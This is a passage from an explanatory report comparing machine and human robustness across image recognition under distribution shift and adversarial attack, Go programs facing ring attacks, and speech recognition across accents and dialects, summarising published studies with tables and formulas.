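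The measured scores come close to that. On the converted scale, AlexNet drops by 0.31 between the two tests and the best 2018 model drops by 0.36. Six years of research had made models much more skilled, which made them much better on new photographs, but it had not made them any less sensitive to the change. Recht and colleagues say that robustness improves with accuracy, because the gap in percentage points narrows. The ratio of error rates is less encouraging. On CIFAR-10, a simpler test they also rebuilt, the error rate about doubled for an early network, from 11.5% to 22.5%, and nearly tripled for the best one, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

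Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Most of the conditions were artificial, such as added noise, simulated fog or deliberate attacks, but seven were natural shifts, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the video frames. The models included 86 whose makers had specifically tried to make them robust.

Most of those attempts did not help with natural shifts. Models that resisted artificial noise were rarely more robust to new photographs. Training against deliberately altered images gave effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video test, but it lowered ordinary accuracy so much that the models scored 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than the same networks trained without it.

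Larger and more varied training data was the only thing that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. A model trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of 1,000 gained 2.1 points of effective robustness on such shifts, and several trained on a billion Instagram photographs gained about 1.5. A large dataset did not guarantee a gain. Of two models trained on the same 300 million Google photographs, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.2.

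### CLIP

In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which Radford and colleagues described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million images from the web and the text that accompanied them. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Each training step takes a batch of image–text pairs and adjusts the networks so that the numbers for each image become more similar to those for its own text and less similar to those for the other texts in the batch.

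This allows a zero-shot test on ImageNet, meaning one without any ImageNet training. The tester writes a caption for each of the 1,000 categories, such as "a photo of a teapot", and CLIP's answer is the category whose caption is closest to the image.

The largest CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as ResNet-101, a conventional network. On ImageNetV2, CLIP fell 6.1 points to 70.1%, while ResNet-101 fell 11.9 points to 64.3%. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 scored 32.6%. Averaging over the seven natural distribution shifts used by Taori and colleagues, Radford and colleagues found that CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under these shifts by up to 75%.

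The 5.8-point improvement on ImageNetV2 equals about three years of ordinary progress. By the fitted line, a gain of that size would normally require 5.2 extra points on ImageNet, and the field had taken from 2015 to 2018 to gain 4.6 (from 78.3% for ResNet-152 to 82.9%). CLIP lost less accuracy than the leading models when the photographs changed, but its 70.1% on the new ones was still below the 72.2% that the best conventional model had reached in 2018.

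Radford and colleagues also fitted CLIP's final layer to the ImageNet training set. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy under the natural shifts fell slightly. Much of what a model learns from ImageNet's training photographs evidently helps only on ImageNet.

Later models of the same type improved on both tests. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenCLIP H, an open reconstruction of CLIP, at 84.4% on ImageNet and 78.3% on ImageNetV2. The fitted line predicts 73.5% on ImageNetV2, so the model's effective robustness is about 5 points. This removes a little under half the predicted drop between the two tests, much as the original CLIP did.

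### Was it the data?

CLIP differed from earlier models in having more data, more varied data, text instead of category labels, a different training objective and a different way of answering. Fang and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of these differences in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. They recovered the original Flickr titles and descriptions for more than 460,000 ImageNet photographs and trained CLIP-style models on them. Despite having captions and CLIP's objective, these models were no more robust than ordinary ImageNet models of the same accuracy. Models trained on a large, varied Flickr collection without its captions were also about as robust as models trained with them. The variety of the training images explained nearly all of CLIP's added robustness.

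CLIP may not be robust at all. If its 400 million training images include sketches, paintings and oddly placed chairs, a test on such images is not a distribution shift for CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They started with LAION-400M, a public web collection of 400 million images, and removed those that resembled the shifted tests more closely than anything in ImageNet's training set does. They then trained CLIP again on the rest. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies could not be the main explanation for CLIP's performance.

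Their next study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), was less favourable to CLIP. It removed whole styles from the training data, not just close matches to the test images. CLIP models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions. A large part of CLIP's success on those tests therefore came from training on images in the same style, even if none of them were similar pictures.

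Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C, the standard test of blur, noise and compression, is no longer unfamiliar to models trained on web images, because many images in the web dataset LAION-400M have these faults. Their own test uses six invented distortions that are unlikely to exist online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs or covering it with stickers cut from other images. One large model scored 99.8% on clean photographs in 16 broad categories but 24.6% on the stickered ones. After training on stickered images it scored 67.4%, so those images still contained much of the information needed to recognise the object.

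Nineteen people also classified the distorted images in a laboratory, over 11,400 trials. The best of 58 models matched the best person on the mosaic and two other distortions, and clearly beat the best person on the remaining three, including the stickers. The objection about training data largely fails here, because the models had almost certainly never seen such images. However, people viewed each picture for only 2.5 seconds, and taking the best of 58 models favours the machines. The original photographs also came from ImageNet, so this is not a test of new photographs.

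The web-trained models do worse on rare objects. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) compares how well GPT-4 and Gemini, general-purpose models by OpenAI and Google, detect products they were not specially trained to detect. The models detected 79–82% of products that are common online, but 30–32% of specialised equipment with fewer than 500 images on the web. The samples were small, with 100 images in the rare group, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. It fits the finding of Fang and colleagues, because if variety in the data produces the robustness, performance should be worst where there is the least data.

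For forecasting, it matters whether a model recognises a sketch through general understanding or because it has seen a million sketches, since collecting more data shortens the lag only for conditions that somebody has already photographed and put online. The distinction doesn't matter to most users.

### Chatbots as image classifiers

Most people now use image recognition through chatbots that accept pictures. Ramachandran and colleagues asked several of these chatbots to classify images by choosing from the ImageNet categories. Their study also includes Model Soups, a specialist image classifier from 2022.

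| Top-1 accuracy | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Soups (specialist) | 90.9% | 84.2% | 6.7 |
| OpenCLIP H | 84.4% | 78.3% | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 71.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 75.8% | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 54.5% | 8.4 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash has no drop, so it would be the most robust model in the table judged by the drop alone, but it is 8 points less accurate than the specialist on the new photographs. Its ImageNet score may also understate how well it recognizes images. Chatbots answer in free text, and the testers gave them many images at a time, so some errors are unrelated to vision.

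Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, measured how much such details matter. They relabelled the photographs in 625 ImageNet categories, allowing several labels, and matched off-list answers to the nearest category. GPT-4o's score rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while the best specialist stayed at 90%, so nearly half of the apparent gap came from ImageNet's labels. A specialist, unlike a chatbot, learns ImageNet's labelling habits, including its mistakes. The group also had people recheck photographs where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels. In about half of the difficult cases, these reviewers adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

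Neither study tested people on the same photographs. The chatbots in both are now old, and OpenAI alone has released several stronger generations since GPT-4o.

More recent comparisons with people use different tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) has 85 puzzles that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as counting the separate regions in a tangle of lines. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%, the best of six leading models, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. These scores don't contradict the results above, because naming the object in a photograph takes one look, but they show that people were still far ahead in a related skill.

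Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tested 37 CLIP-type models on 560 unusual concepts, including fictional things, objects from particular cultures and things whose appearance has changed over time. On the harder half of the images, average recognition was 22.8% for models released in 2021, 48.4% for 2022, 41.1% for 2023, 51.4% for 2024 and 52.4% for 2025. Progress seems to have slowed after 2022, but the evidence is weak. Some images are computer-generated, there is no human score for comparison, and "recognition" means that a similarity score passed a threshold, not that the model chose the right name. The researchers also selected the harder images by keeping those that an early CLIP model matched poorly, which makes the 2021 models look worse.

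### Photographs from later years

The photographs in ImageNet and ImageNetV2 all come from roughly the same period, so neither test can measure how well models perform as the world changes. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) used 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013. They trained models to tell male from female portraits using all photographs up to a certain year, then tested them on photographs from later years.

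Convolutional networks, the type AlexNet made popular, were the most accurate on portraits from the training period, at almost 93%, but lost the most accuracy on later ones, up to 13.9 points. They had learned to rely on details around the eyes, which separated the sexes well in one period and less well once hairstyles, clothes and cameras changed. Holzinger and Colletti also took nine networks, including CLIP, that had already been trained on large general collections, and trained only a final layer on the portraits. These were less accurate within the training period and lost 7.9 to 10.4 points. The simplest networks lost only about 7 points, mostly because their accuracy was so low to begin with.

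The comparison probably overstates how well pretrained networks cope with change over time. Pretraining data from the modern web includes modern hairstyles, even if a network's final layer is trained only on portraits up to 1950. It can't include the hairstyles of 2040. Telling the sexes apart in tiny portraits is a much narrower task than recognising 1,000 kinds of thing. The study shows that models lose accuracy over time, but not how long the loss would take to fix. It also has no human score for comparison, although a person from 1950 would presumably have made some mistakes with portraits from the 1970s.

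### The lag under six definitions

The lag between the 2015 headline and dependable recognition of new photographs ranges from a few years to more than ten, depending on the threshold. The first two rows below show the time from when a leading system reached a score on the old photographs to when some system reached the same score on the new ones.

| Condition and threshold | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
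| New photographs, 2013 contest winner's top-5 score | 2013 | 2018 or earlier | at most 5 years |
| New photographs, best 2018 model's top-1 score | 2018 | 2022 or earlier | at most 4 years |
| Artificial distortions, people's accuracy | 2015 | about 2021 | about 6 years |
| New photographs, average accuracy of five trained people | 2015 | after 2020, perhaps 2022 | over 5 years, perhaps 7 |
| New photographs, a drop under one point at a leading level of accuracy | 2015 | open when last measured (2025) | at least 10 years |
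| Homes around the world, equal accuracy in every region | 2015 | open when last measured (2023) | at least 8 years |

The evidence that the lag has ended is strongest for distorted images. Geirhos and colleagues reported in *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (2021) that the best models exceeded people on most of their distorted-image tests. Four years later, the best models also held up on new distortions that Li and colleagues invented to test them.

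It is harder to tell whether and when models matched trained people on new photographs. In 2020 the best model scored 5 points below the five people's average of 94.6%. No later test seems to have compared people and models on the same photographs with the same scoring, so any date is a rough estimate. Model Soups has a top-1 accuracy of 84.2% on ImageNetV2. On ImageNet, multi-label scoring adds a median of 8.9 points to a model's top-1 score. Adding a similar amount to the Model Soups score would give about 93%, which is within the five people's range (91.1% to 96.7%) but a little below their average. This lag may therefore have ended around 2022 or soon after. Checking this would take a few hundred hours of careful labelling.

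The regional lag is the most worrying of those that remain, because general progress has not been closing it. Richards and colleagues tested nearly 100 models on household photographs from around the world in *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023). Accuracy differed between regions by 7 to 20 points, even for CLIP models. The gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest, because newer models had improved most in the regions where accuracy was already high.

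The length of the lag depends as much on the start date as on the threshold. Machines did not match human accuracy on ImageNet itself until about 2020 if the standard is the five trained people rather than the one person behind the 5.1% figure. If machines then matched people on new photographs in about 2022, the lag was two years rather than the seven counted from the 2015 headline, which was about five years premature.

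## Image recognition under deliberate attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a program gets it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posted in December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues described image-recognition networks that misclassified photographs after changes too small for people to see. Researchers knew about this weakness 14 months before the February 2015 headline about machines beating people on ImageNet.

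### Robust accuracy

To measure resistance to attack, researchers first fix which changes an attacker may make to an image. The most common rule limits how much each pixel's red, green and blue values can change. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as horses and trucks, the usual limit is 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the scale.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the program gets right under every permitted change:

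robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ min over |δ| ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

Here *f* is the program, *xᵢ* is one of the *n* images, *yᵢ* is its correct label, *δ* is the change and *ε* is the limit. The bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because the formula takes the minimum, an image counts as a failure if any allowed change produces a wrong answer.

A program can have high ordinary accuracy and no robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant networks, includes for comparison an ordinary network that scores 94.78% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under attack.

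An image recognition network can withstand random noise and still fail on a chosen change of the same size, because many tiny changes can add up. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose a program multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and its answer depends on the total. Randomly raising or lowering each number by 0.03 typically shifts the total by only about 0.017, because most of the effects cancel. An attacker who matches each change to the sign of its weight shifts the total by 0.92, about 55 times as much. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in 2014 that real networks, though more complicated, behave enough like this program to have the same weakness.

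### Adversarial training

The most successful defence is to train the network on attacked images. Madry and colleagues put this in its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The loss *L* measures how wrong the network's answer is, *θ* stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and E is the average over training images. The inner part finds the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts *θ* to reduce the loss on those altered images. Training alternates between the two, so the network is always trained on attacks that target its current weaknesses.

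Finding the exact worst change is impractical for a large network, so developers approximate it with a short search. A ten-step search multiplies the computation needed for each round of training by about nine, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on ordinary photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. At the usual limits on how much an attacker can alter an image, the adversarially trained networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Only two of the 186 beat their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point. A hospital or carmaker using such a network would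 have to accept more everyday mistakes in return for protection against attacks that may never happen.

### Why early defences failed

Many early defences worked only against the attacks their inventors had tried. Most attacks follow the gradient, which measures how the network's loss responds to tiny changes in the image. If a defender rounds off part of the calculation so that tiny changes don't affect the loss, these attacks have no gradient to follow and fail, and the network appears robust. But images that fool the network still exist, and an attacker can find them with a different search method.

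In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the other one partly.

Researchers who invented defences had little reason to search hard for attacks that would defeat their own work, and each group tested in its own way. In 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. A network scores on an image only if it classifies it correctly under all four. RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every entry, which made results from different groups comparable. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 near the bottom of its CIFAR-10 list have accuracies between 89% and 94% on unaltered images, but between 0% and 1.35% under attack.

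AutoAttack can still miss a harmful change, so its score is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. One entry, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to it, and so lost first place. Another entry's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. The entry rules reduce this problem by restricting the kinds of defence allowed. According to RobustBench, defences that break the rules often make attacks harder to carry out without making the network more robust.

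A mathematical proof can instead provide a lower limit on accuracy under attack. One small network on the list provably withstands every permitted change on 32.24% of the images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%, so its robustness is known almost exactly. However, it gets only 44.73% of unaltered images right.

### Eight years of progress on CIFAR-10

The table gives the best robust accuracy at various dates, a series forecasters have also tried to predict. All the scores come from AutoAttack or a slightly stronger test, so those for 2017 and 2019 are from later retests of older networks. The first six rows are from the RobustBench leaderboard. The last is from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, and is not on the leaderboard.

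| Date | Main ingredient | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| October 2020 | A larger network, with extra photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| March 2021 | Better ways of varying the training images | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
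| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | A different type of network, trained for longer | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The failure rate under attack fell from 56% to 34% in a little over three years, but took over four more years to reach 25%. Halving it took nearly seven years. Ordinary accuracy rose over the same period, so the conflict between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack has become milder.

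Much of the progress came from more training images. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that the record for networks trained without additional data had reached only 61.10% by 2022. Wu and colleagues tested the effect directly by training the same type of network on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. Under a simpler attack than AutoAttack, the network scored 56.9% when trained only on CIFAR-10's photographs and 73.8% when trained with nine synthetic images for every real one. More varied data also explained most of CLIP's advantage on new photographs, so the two kinds of robustness share at least one remedy.

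The leaderboard has barely changed since. The newest network in Bunzel's July 2026 survey of it dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 73.71% network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. This may only mean that fewer people are submitting entries, as the missing 2025 result suggests.

### ImageNet

The usual limit on ImageNet is 4 steps instead of the 8 used on CIFAR-10, so scores on the two are not comparable. The best ImageNet result in early 2023 was 59.6%. In January 2024, Wang, Li and colleagues reported 71.0% in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, with 83.9% accuracy on unaltered photographs. Their network had a billion parameters, five times as many as the largest earlier networks, and was trained on more than a billion images from the web. Training took about 15 times as much computation as it had for the previous record.

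An 11-point gain in a year shows that greater scale can still produce large jumps. The network was trained against only one kind of change, in which each number has its own limit, and its protection against other kinds was uneven. It scored 70.4% when the limit applied to the overall size of the change, and 46.7% when it applied to the sum of all the changes, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels heavily. Attackers outside these tests do not have to keep to any of the limits.

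This result is also missing from the leaderboard. Bunzel reports that the leaderboard's top ImageNet entry has a robust accuracy of 62.12% and an accuracy of 78.80% on unaltered photographs. The best ordinary networks score 91.0% on unaltered photographs, so choosing the robust one would raise the error rate on them from 9.0% to 21.2%.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why such a simple collection of pictures was still unsolved after a decade. One possible answer was that nobody had used enough computing power. To test this, they trained networks of eight sizes, with between 6 million and 316 million adjustable numbers, on up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas for how the loss under attack falls as training grows. When the synthetic images are perfect, the formula is:

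L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

*N* is the size of the network and *D* is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the data grows. *E* is the loss that remains no matter how large both become. For imperfect images, *B* and *E* also depend on image quality. The group fitted this version to four generators, and it accurately predicted the results for two others.

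The formula implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of the size reached 71.59%, compared with the record holder's 70.69%. With more computation, a larger network set a new leaderboard record of 73.71%.

The long-range prediction was that robust accuracy would level off at around 90%, even with unlimited perfect synthetic images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. The record-setting network had needed a little over 10²¹, so the increase would be about a billionfold, or 30 doublings. That would take about 15 years even if researchers doubled the computing they devoted to this one problem every six months.

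Those numbers come from extending a curve across nine powers of ten. The curve describes only one family of networks, WideResNets, and Wu and colleagues passed 73.71% the next year with a different design. The estimate is better evidence that solving the problem through scale alone would take a lot of compute than that a solution is centuries away. Bartoldson and colleagues hoped for better algorithms and network designs.

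### Pictures that people also misread

The ceiling might have come from a flaw in the formula, so the group examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three people classified the altered versions and then the originals, rating their confidence each time. GPT-4 also classified the altered versions.

The people classified about 64% of the altered images correctly on average, 25% lower than on the originals. Assuming they would also have classified correctly every image the network did, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, very close to the ceiling the formula had predicted.

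Many of the altered pictures no longer showed what their labels described. The group counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise. The attacks most likely had these effects because meaningless specks don't change a robust network's answer, so an attacker has to alter what the picture appears to show.

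| Accuracy under attack | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 not judged invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Removing the invalid images raises the network's score but leaves its gap with people at about 17 points. The network goes from making nearly three times as many errors as people to almost six times as many. Most of its failures were on pictures that people could still recognize.

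The human figures are rough. All three participants belonged to the research team, and the estimate assumes they would have made no mistakes on the other 7,371 images. The validity rule also raises the human score, because it removes many of the images people got wrong. Most importantly, the attack was designed to fool the network. An attacker who could search for changes that fool a particular person would presumably lower that person's score further, so 90% is a generous estimate of human robustness.

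### Should the finishing line be 100% or human performance?

If the threshold is 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the lag will never end, because some attacks change what a picture shows. When a picture of a horse has been altered to look like a dog, no program can be expected to answer "horse", and that answer would be wrong. A 100% threshold would make sense only if the test excluded such changes, as Bartoldson and colleagues recommend.

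The human level of about 90% is reachable in principle. In 2025, ten years after the 2015 ImageNet headline, the best network was still about 15 points short. If the failure rate keeps halving roughly every seven years, networks will reach human level around 2034, for a lag of about 19 years. This estimate is rough because progress should slow if there really is a ceiling near 90%, while the jump on ImageNet shows that one large investment can save years. No comparable human score is available for ImageNet itself, so the lag there is also ongoing, but there is no clear score that would end it.

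A network could match people's score and still classify pictures differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust ImageNet networks labelled differently. One network might confidently label a picture a lion while the other labelled it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four networks each agreed with people about half the time, but the design guarantees that average because every choice matches only one network in the pair. The results are more informative for 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

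The pictures were deliberately unusual, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary photographs, but they suggest that a system with high robust accuracy could still make mistakes no person would. A user who needs a machine to fail only where people fail would therefore need a stricter threshold than a human-level score.

### Does the same thing happen in Go?

Go is a good test of whether adversarial examples are peculiar to photographs, which contain thousands of numbers that an attacker can adjust. Tseng and colleagues chose the game because robustness ought to be easier there. Programs play far better than people, and an attacker can act only through legal moves and cannot win by making the right answer ambiguous. A stronger defence also need not make ordinary play worse, because the game has only one winner.

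The headline result came in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The ring attack on KataGo appeared in November 2022. For more than six years, anyone judging Go programs by their ordinary games would have found no lag. The Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team also beat several other superhuman programs with the same trick, so the weakness was not limited to KataGo.

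KataGo's developer began repairs in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. That share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more kinds of ring. Researchers responded by retraining the original attacker against each new version of KataGo.

| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Ring attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
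| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The rows don't show a clean trend, because the attackers differ and the last version searched more deeply. KataGo plays at a superhuman level when it searches only 64 positions per move. The May 2024 version searched a thousand times as many and still lost more than half its games to the attacker. The repairs did lower the attackers' win rates, and they probably left fewer kinds of ring that work.

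Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence, in which 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker. By the end, KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, but the final attacker still won 42% of its games at the deepest search level. A newly trained attacker that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% at a shallower level. Training it took less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program. Attackers have an advantage because any one trick the defender fails to stop is enough.

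The group also tried a vision transformer, the design that Wu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. It also failed, which ruled out KataGo's convolutional network as the cause, and the group now suspects the training method. A program that learns by playing against itself seldom meets a strategy that neither side would choose, so it can keep misjudging rings without losing because of them.

Robust performance in Go still lagged in May 2024, eight years after the 2016 headline result. The predicted ceiling on CIFAR-10 does not explain this lag, since even amateurs can learn to defend against attacks that use rings of stones.

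## Speech recognition across accents and dialects

Speech recognition programs turn spoken words into text. Researchers usually score them by word error rate, which compares a program's transcript with a careful human one:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here *S* is the number of words the program replaced, *D* is the number it left out, *I* is the number it added, and *N* is the number the person spoke. Suppose someone says "please tell my sister that the train leaves at nine", which is ten words, and the program writes "please tell my sister the rain leaves at about nine". The program left out "that", replaced "train" with "rain" and added "about", so its word error rate is 3/10, or 30%. The rate can go above 100% if a program adds enough words. All errors count equally, so replacing "train" with "rain" raises the rate no more than leaving out "that".

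The accent gap is the difference in word error rate between a standard variety of a language and another variety.

### The parity claims of 2016 and 2017

The headline milestone is *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, which Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft published in October 2016. They used a standard test made up of American telephone calls. In the Switchboard part, strangers discuss an assigned topic, while in CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. To get a human score, Microsoft added the recordings to a commercial transcription firm's weekly workload without comment. One person typed each transcript and a second corrected it.

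Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM thought the human error rates from an earlier measurement looked high, because an older estimate put human error at 4%. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they had three experienced transcribers work on the same calls and a fourth check the results.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
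| Microsoft's program (revised figures, February 2017) | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's program (March 2017) | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's program beat people on Switchboard by 0.1 percentage points, or about 21 words out of 21,400. IBM's program was more accurate than Microsoft's on both Switchboard and CallHome but did not match IBM's best transcriber on either. On CallHome, even the least accurate of IBM's three transcribers had a lower error rate before checking (8.7%) than the program did. The IBM group concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard but far off on CallHome.

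Switchboard was also an unusually easy test for a machine, because 36 of its 40 speakers appear in the training data. IBM trained its program on about 1,975 hours of calls, only 15 of them from CallHome. Moving from Switchboard's calls between strangers to CallHome's calls between friends and relatives raised the program's error rate by 87% and the best transcriber's by 33%. The program was therefore less robust than a person to a change in speaking style, even before accents are considered.

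### Black and white speakers in five commercial systems

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested speech-to-text services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. Many of the Black speakers used African American English, a variety with its own pronunciation and grammar. The researchers cut the interviews into clips of 5 to 50 seconds and selected 2,141 clips from each group, matched for age, gender and clip length.

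The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five services had a large gap. Microsoft's service was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's was the least accurate, with 45% and 23%. The error rate was above 50% for 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

Koenecke and colleagues considered three possible causes. One was vocabulary, but the services' vocabularies included 98–99% of the words each group of speakers used. Another was grammar. Speech recognition systems of the time combined an acoustic model, which matches sounds to words, with a language model, which predicts which words are likely to follow each other. The companies' language models were secret, so the researchers used public ones. GPT-2, for example, rated "he a pastor", a typical African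 American construction, as less likely than "he's a pastor". Over whole transcripts, however, it predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better than the white speakers', partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words.

The remaining explanation was the sound of the speech, so Koenecke and colleagues compared 206 short phrases that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said, word for word. Averaged over the five services, the error rate was 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. They concluded that the acoustic models caused the gap, probably because the companies had trained them on too little Black speech.

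### Did the recordings cause the gap?

The identical phrases came from the same interviews as the rest of the speech, so comparing them could not separate the effect of a speaker's pronunciation from that of recording quality. Interviewers used cassette tape in Princeville, North Carolina, where 21 of the 73 Black speakers lived, and recorded digitally everywhere else. Koenecke and colleagues mentioned this but thought it unlikely to affect their main results.

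Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, found that recording quality could matter a great deal. They ran Whisper, a speech recognition program that OpenAI released in 2022, on a larger version of the same collection of interviews with Black speakers. Its error rate was 56% on the Princeville tapes, about twice its rate for two places in Georgia. The error rate was 29% on 316 utterances by Black residents of Princeville from a documentary that a professional crew had filmed there. People may speak more carefully to a film crew, but poor sound probably explains much of the difference. Human transcribers in the 2020 study also had some trouble, marking something as unintelligible in 16% of the Black speakers' clips and 11% of the white speakers' clips, although leaving out the doubtful clips barely changed the results.

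Poor tapes explain at most part of the gap. Interviewers recorded the speakers from Washington, DC, and Rochester, New York, digitally in the same year. The median error rate was 31% in Washington and 20% in Rochester, compared with 15% and 18% at the two Californian sites where the white speakers lived. The Rochester speakers used about half as many features of African American English per word as the Washington speakers. Among these digital recordings, the error rate was higher where the dialect was stronger, although two cities are a small sample.

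Studies with better-matched recordings also find a gap. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared speakers from one region, the Pacific Northwest, who read the same word lists under the same recording conditions. They tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM as they stood in 2022. The average error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican American speakers. IBM's service had the same error rate, 21%, for African American and white speakers. Each group had only four speakers, so one person with an error rate 20 points above the others' could have produced the whole five-point gap between African American and white speakers.

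Fair-Speech, a much larger collection released by Meta, has about 26,500 recordings of 593 Americans reading the same prompts for a voice assistant. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) estimated how noisy each recording was and adjusted for it statistically. Error rates still differed between ethnic groups in all 34 combinations of model and numerical precision that it checked. The adjustment raised the ratio between the highest and lowest group's error rates by 15% on average, so noise had been hiding part of the difference. The adjustment did not cover echo or distortion, which could still account for some of the gap.

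Dialect therefore probably explains only part of the 16-point gap from 2020, but the evidence for a real gap is strong.

### Sixteen systems from 2021 to 2025

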